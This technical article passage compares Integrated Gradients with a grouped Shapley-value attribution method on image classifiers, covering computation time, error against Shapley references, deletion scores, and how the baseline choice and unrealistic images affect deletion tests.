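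A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features, since each pixel has three colour values. Going through the features one at a time in a single order takes 150,529 calls to the model, while going through them in eight groups takes eight gradient calculations. Schut and colleagues timed both methods on the same computer. They used a small network for Fashion MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and two ImageNet classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image in patches.

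| Seconds per random order | Fashion MNIST | ResNet50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single features (Shapley value) | 0.33 | 696 | 6,064 |
| 64 groups | 0.20 | 1.85 | 2.24 |
| 8 groups | 0.014 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 1 group (one sample of IG) | 0.002 | 0.021 | 0.045 |

Evaluating 1,024 orders on ResNet50 takes about four minutes per image with eight groups and more than eight days with single features. IG is much faster than either, taking about five seconds for 256 samples on ResNet50 at the speed in the table. The transformer is slower than ResNet50, partly because it takes larger images (384 × 384 pixels).

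### How far IG is from the Shapley value on images

With small Fashion MNIST images, Schut and colleagues could get close to the true Shapley value by sampling 10,000 orders of single features. For 40 images, they measured how far other attribution maps were from this reference, using the relative squared error

$$\frac{\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2}{\lVert \hat{y} \rVert^2},$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the reference map and $y$ the map under test. A perfect match scores 0, and a map of zeros scores 1. A second, independent run of 10,000 orders scored close to 0, so the reference had almost settled.

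IG's error stayed above 1.1, so by this measure a blank map approximates the Shapley value better than IG does on this network. Using 10,000 orders with eight or more groups brought the error very close to zero.

This is strong evidence that the gap can be large in a trained model, but two maps can still have something in common when the score is above 1. For example, the Shapley values plus random noise 5% larger than the values themselves would score about 1.1. Schut and colleagues describe a similar pattern in IG's maps, with strongly positive and negative credits side by side even in nearly uniform parts of an image. These credits largely cancel in the total, so completeness does not keep them small, but each one adds to the squared error.

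The evidence on ImageNet is less direct because nobody can compute a settled Shapley map there. At 696 seconds per order, 10,000 orders would take about 80 days for a single image on ResNet50. As substitute references, Schut and colleagues used their own method with 128 groups and 10,000 orders, and a short Shapley run. The short run used 100 orders on only 16 images for ResNet50, and 30 orders on only 8 images for the transformer.

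IG stayed above 1.1 against both references. Measured against the 128-group map, the group method's results changed little beyond 16 groups on the transformer and 64 on ResNet50. That suggests they had settled near the Shapley value, though the 128-group map comes from the method under test. The short Shapley runs are independent of that method, but they are too noisy to confirm close agreement. Schut and colleagues compared methods using eight groups, fewer than the number at which the ImageNet results settled.

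### Deletion scores

The comparison of methods used the deletion score. A program ranks the features by attribution and replaces them with baseline values one after another, starting with the highest. If $f_k$ is the output after $k$ replacements, the score is the average

$$\frac{1}{n+1} \sum_{k=0}^{n} f_k .$$

If the output depends most on the top-ranked features, it drops early and the score is low. Schut and colleagues tested about 1,000 images per network, with 200 evenly spaced points on each curve and the average colour as the baseline. In the table, SmoothGrad means averaging a method's maps over 25 noisy copies of the image.

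| Mean deletion score (lower is better) | Fashion MNIST | ResNet50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight groups | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| IG | 0.216 | 0.060 | 0.118 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.093 | 0.033 | 0.075 |
| Guided IG with SmoothGrad | 0.161 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| Random ranking | 0.537 | 0.160 | 0.514 |

The group method had the best mean on all three networks, and IG's scores were about four to five times as high on the two ImageNet classifiers. Part of this advantage comes from more computation, since the group method used 8,192 gradients per image and plain IG used 256.

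IG with SmoothGrad, which uses 6,400 gradients, is a closer comparison. It still follows straight lines from the baseline to each noisy copy of the input, but it removes between 45% and 77% of IG's disadvantage. Much of IG's poor score therefore comes from noise that averaging can reduce without moving any feature separately. SmoothGrad made the group method's scores slightly worse.

A method can also score low without approximating the Shapley value. Guided IG's credits can be far from the Shapley value, yet when combined with SmoothGrad it practically tied with the group method on the transformer. Its scores were lower on the worst images, with 5% of images scoring above 0.066, compared with 0.096 for the group method.

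### What the deletion test rewards

Every image in a deletion test combines original pixels with baseline pixels, so if the test uses the same baseline as the attribution, each image is a corner of the box. The test follows one edge path backwards, from the input to the baseline. It therefore evaluates the model at corners that the Shapley value uses but IG's diagonal does not pass through.

For example, when the model outputs the maximum of three features, the Shapley value at $(1, 2, 3)$ ranks $x_3$ first, then $x_2$ and $x_1$. Setting them to zero in this order gives outputs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, for a score of 1.5. IG gives all the credit to $x_3$ and cannot rank the other two. If $x_1$ is set to zero before $x_2$, the outputs are 3, 2, 2 and 0, and the score rises to 1.75. IG's credits are correct for the straight path, but they do not show how the other features affect the output once $x_3$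 is set to zero.

The ranking of methods also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove this for linear models. IG is among the methods with the best possible deletion score if the test sets pixels to zero, but the plain gradient is best if the test adds random noise instead. Setting a pixel to zero changes the output by the pixel's value times its weight, which is its IG credit, while the effect of added noise depends only on the weight. When they compared more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, the deletion rankings changed considerably from one replacement to another.

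The same dependence appeared when Schut and colleagues varied the baselines on ResNet50. They computed attributions with each of five baselines and evaluated each result with all five, for 25 combinations. Each cell in the next table gives IG's deletion score first and the group method's second.

| Attribution baseline | Tested with black | White | Average colour | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
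| Black | 0.031 / 0.011 | 0.080 / 0.183 | 0.114 / 0.128 | 0.063 / 0.055 | 0.146 / 0.160 |
| White | 0.089 / 0.172 | 0.028 / 0.011 | 0.103 / 0.097 | 0.056 / 0.027 | 0.131 / 0.120 |
| Average colour | 0.077 / 0.090 | 0.057 / 0.070 | 0.060 / 0.014 | 0.045 / 0.013 | 0.092 / 0.035 |
| Noise | 0.050 / 0.046 | 0.028 / 0.020 | 0.049 / 0.018 | 0.009 / 0.005 | 0.076 / 0.037 |
| Blur | 0.057 / 0.074 | 0.043 / 0.060 | 0.068 / 0.027 | 0.039 / 0.017 | 0.071 / 0.016 |

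The group method wins in all five cases where the attribution and the test use the same baseline. In the 20 cases where the baselines differ, it wins 12 and IG wins 8. The mean score with matching baselines is 0.040 for IG and 0.011 for the group method. With different baselines, the means are 0.073 and 0.072, so the group method's average advantage nearly disappears.

The cases with different baselines are not a neutral test either. An attribution from a black baseline explains how the output differs from that of a black image, and there is no reason to expect it to predict the effect of painting pixels white. For someone who wants to know which pixels to black out, the matched test is the right one, and the group method identifies them better than IG. But this result does not apply to other ways of removing pixels, and it does not show that IG miscalculates credit along its own path.

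### Unrealistic images in the test

Partly blacked-out photographs are also unlike anything in the training data, so the output may drop because the image is strange and not because information was lost. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, criticise deletion tests for this reason. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of the removed area leaks information and strongly affects the scores. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, for instance, the hole still has the bird's outline.

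Unrealistic images may be less of a problem for deletion scores than they seem. Picard and colleagues measured how far the images were from the training data as the network represents them. About 80% of the deletion score built up while the images were still fairly ordinary, because the output is highest at the start, when few pixels have changed. Insertion, the reverse test, starts from the baseline and adds the top-ranked pixels first. About 80% of its score came from unrealistic images. Its rankings were more stable across baselines, but Picard and colleagues suspect it mainly rewards methods that quickly make the image look normal to the network.

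Zhu and colleagues propose filling the removed areas with realistic content from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Picard and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A good attribution ranks the snow highest, so the deletion test removes it first. The generator then fills the gap with more snow, because the rest of the image shows a dog in a winter landscape. The classifier's output hardly changes, so the attribution gets a poor score even though it found the right pixels.
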